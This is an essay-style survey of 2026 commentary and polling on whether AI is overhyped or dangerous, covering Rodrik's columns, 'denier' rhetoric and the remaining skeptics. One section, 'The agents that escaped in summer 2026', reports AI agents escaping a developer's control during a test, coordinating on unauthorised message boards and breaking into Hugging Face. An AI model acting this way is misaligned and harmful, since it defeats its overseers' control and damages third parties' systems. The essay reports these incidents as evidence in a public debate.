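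Rodrik's memory of his earlier opinions seems accurate. In his April 2026 column *To work for us, AI must not think for us*, he still saw the choice of research questions as his to make, though he could imagine being tempted to hand it over. His experiments are weaker evidence about AI, because nobody compared the memo with a professional economist's in a blind test, and he was the only judge of the jokes. The language of grief also makes early doubt sound like denial, but people who saw the chatbots of 2022 invent facts had good reason to doubt them. The philosopher Benjamin Bratton had already used the same title and metaphor in *The Five Stages Of AI Grief*.

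Rodrik rejects the last stage, acceptance, because companies, professions and governments can still decide how people use AI, whereas a patient cannot control a terminal illness. He compares AI to a drug that improves an athlete's performance but later damages her health. He recommends following the example of Odysseus, who had himself tied to the mast so that he could not steer towards the Sirens.

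The New Indian Express' *Modern-day Ulysses on AI sea* replies that Odysseus relied on his crew to restrain him, and they tied him tighter when he begged them to let him go. A student with an essay due at midnight has no one to do this, so the column proposes rules like those for airline pilots, who must make three take-offs and landings every 90 days to keep carrying passengers. Lawyers and accountants might have to do a certain number of cases or audits without AI. This is a better proposal than relying on willpower, and it makes sense only if AI is good enough to tempt people to stop thinking.

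### The agents that escaped in summer 2026

In late July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had escaped its control during a test and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR later investigated and found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on boards they were not supposed to have, and that about 700 had joined the attack. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026) lists further break-ins by agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. A researcher at one of these companies resigned and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

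Futrelle's article appeared in *The Nation*, one of the magazines that *Transformer* had criticised seven months earlier. The magazine had previously published the claim that AI "knows" things only as a calculator does, and was now telling readers to be afraid and calling for aggressive regulation. This shows how quickly the subject of the argument had changed, though not that anyone changed his mind, since different people wrote the two articles. Futrelle thought the agents were persistent and well coordinated, but not superhumanly intelligent.

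The incidents are evidence against both the claim that AI is useless and the claim that it is reliable. The agents were capable enough to break into a company's computers, but OpenAI had not wanted them to do so. A program can be good at reaching a goal and bad at sticking to what its users intended, so a critic who had spent years complaining about unreliable chatbots could fairly present the attack as a more serious example of the same problem.

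Politicians on the left and right began to make similar demands. In September, the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and the right-wing activist Steve Bannon jointly called for more regulation of Silicon Valley, according to an editorial in The National, a newspaper in Abu Dhabi. The editorial argues that slowing the industry down and building off switches into AI systems are ordinary precautions. Some critics on the left now credit AI with more ability than the evidence supports. In *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State*, an interview with the historian Jill Lepore, Hedges says AI systems have far greater cognitive ability than humans, but he sees the greatest danger in the people who own them.

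These events probably affected commentators and politicians more directly than they affected the poll results above. Pew and Quinnipiac had finished their surveys before OpenAI disclosed the attack, so the incidents cannot explain why so many Americans were already worried.

The meaning of "denier" also changed. Mounk had used it for people who thought AI was unimportant, while Futrelle used it for people who thought AI was safe. Someone can easily hold one of these views without the other. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, remains sceptical of scenarios in which AI exterminates humanity, such as the worse of the two endings in *AI 2027*. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote that scenario, has put the chance of human extinction from AI between one in five and one in three. He challenged Pinker to a public debate for money, but Pinker declined because he thinks competitive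 debates are a poor way to find the truth.

### People who still doubt that AI works

Some people still doubt AI's capabilities, and they have little in common politically. In July 2026 the media scholar Olivier Jutel described the AI industry as a "monstrous waste of money and resources" in *Left-Bashing in the AI Bubble*. Mind Matters' *Heavens! Are You an AI Denialist?* (2026) defends critics of AI from a very different position. The Discovery Institute, best known for promoting intelligent design, publishes Mind Matters, which regularly argues that human minds can do things no computer can. Researchers such as LeCun and Marcus doubt LLMs in particular and want to replace or add to them.

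Some people who know about software also have doubts, including two readers who commented on Mounk's essay. One, a programmer who works on AI, still considers "stochastic parrot" an accurate description and thinks that most improvements are patches for particular problems. The other says that LLMs have no common sense, can't handle large programming tasks and could never make money. METR's task horizons show that AI can now complete much longer programming tasks than it could when Mounk's essay appeared. Profits remain uncertain, because a company with high sales can still spend more than it earns.

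Many ordinary users have narrower doubts. In a February 2026 YouGov poll, 63 per cent of Americans had used AI and 58 per cent had little or no trust in it. Weimer (2026), in *Americans See AI's Promise. They Just Don't Trust It*, reports that a majority expect AI to open up new possibilities and relieve suffering, but three-quarters think it cannot make ethical decisions. Some of them may mean that a chatbot reasons badly about right and wrong, which researchers could test by giving it difficult cases. Others may agree with Weizenbaum that a machine should not make such decisions, however well it reasons.
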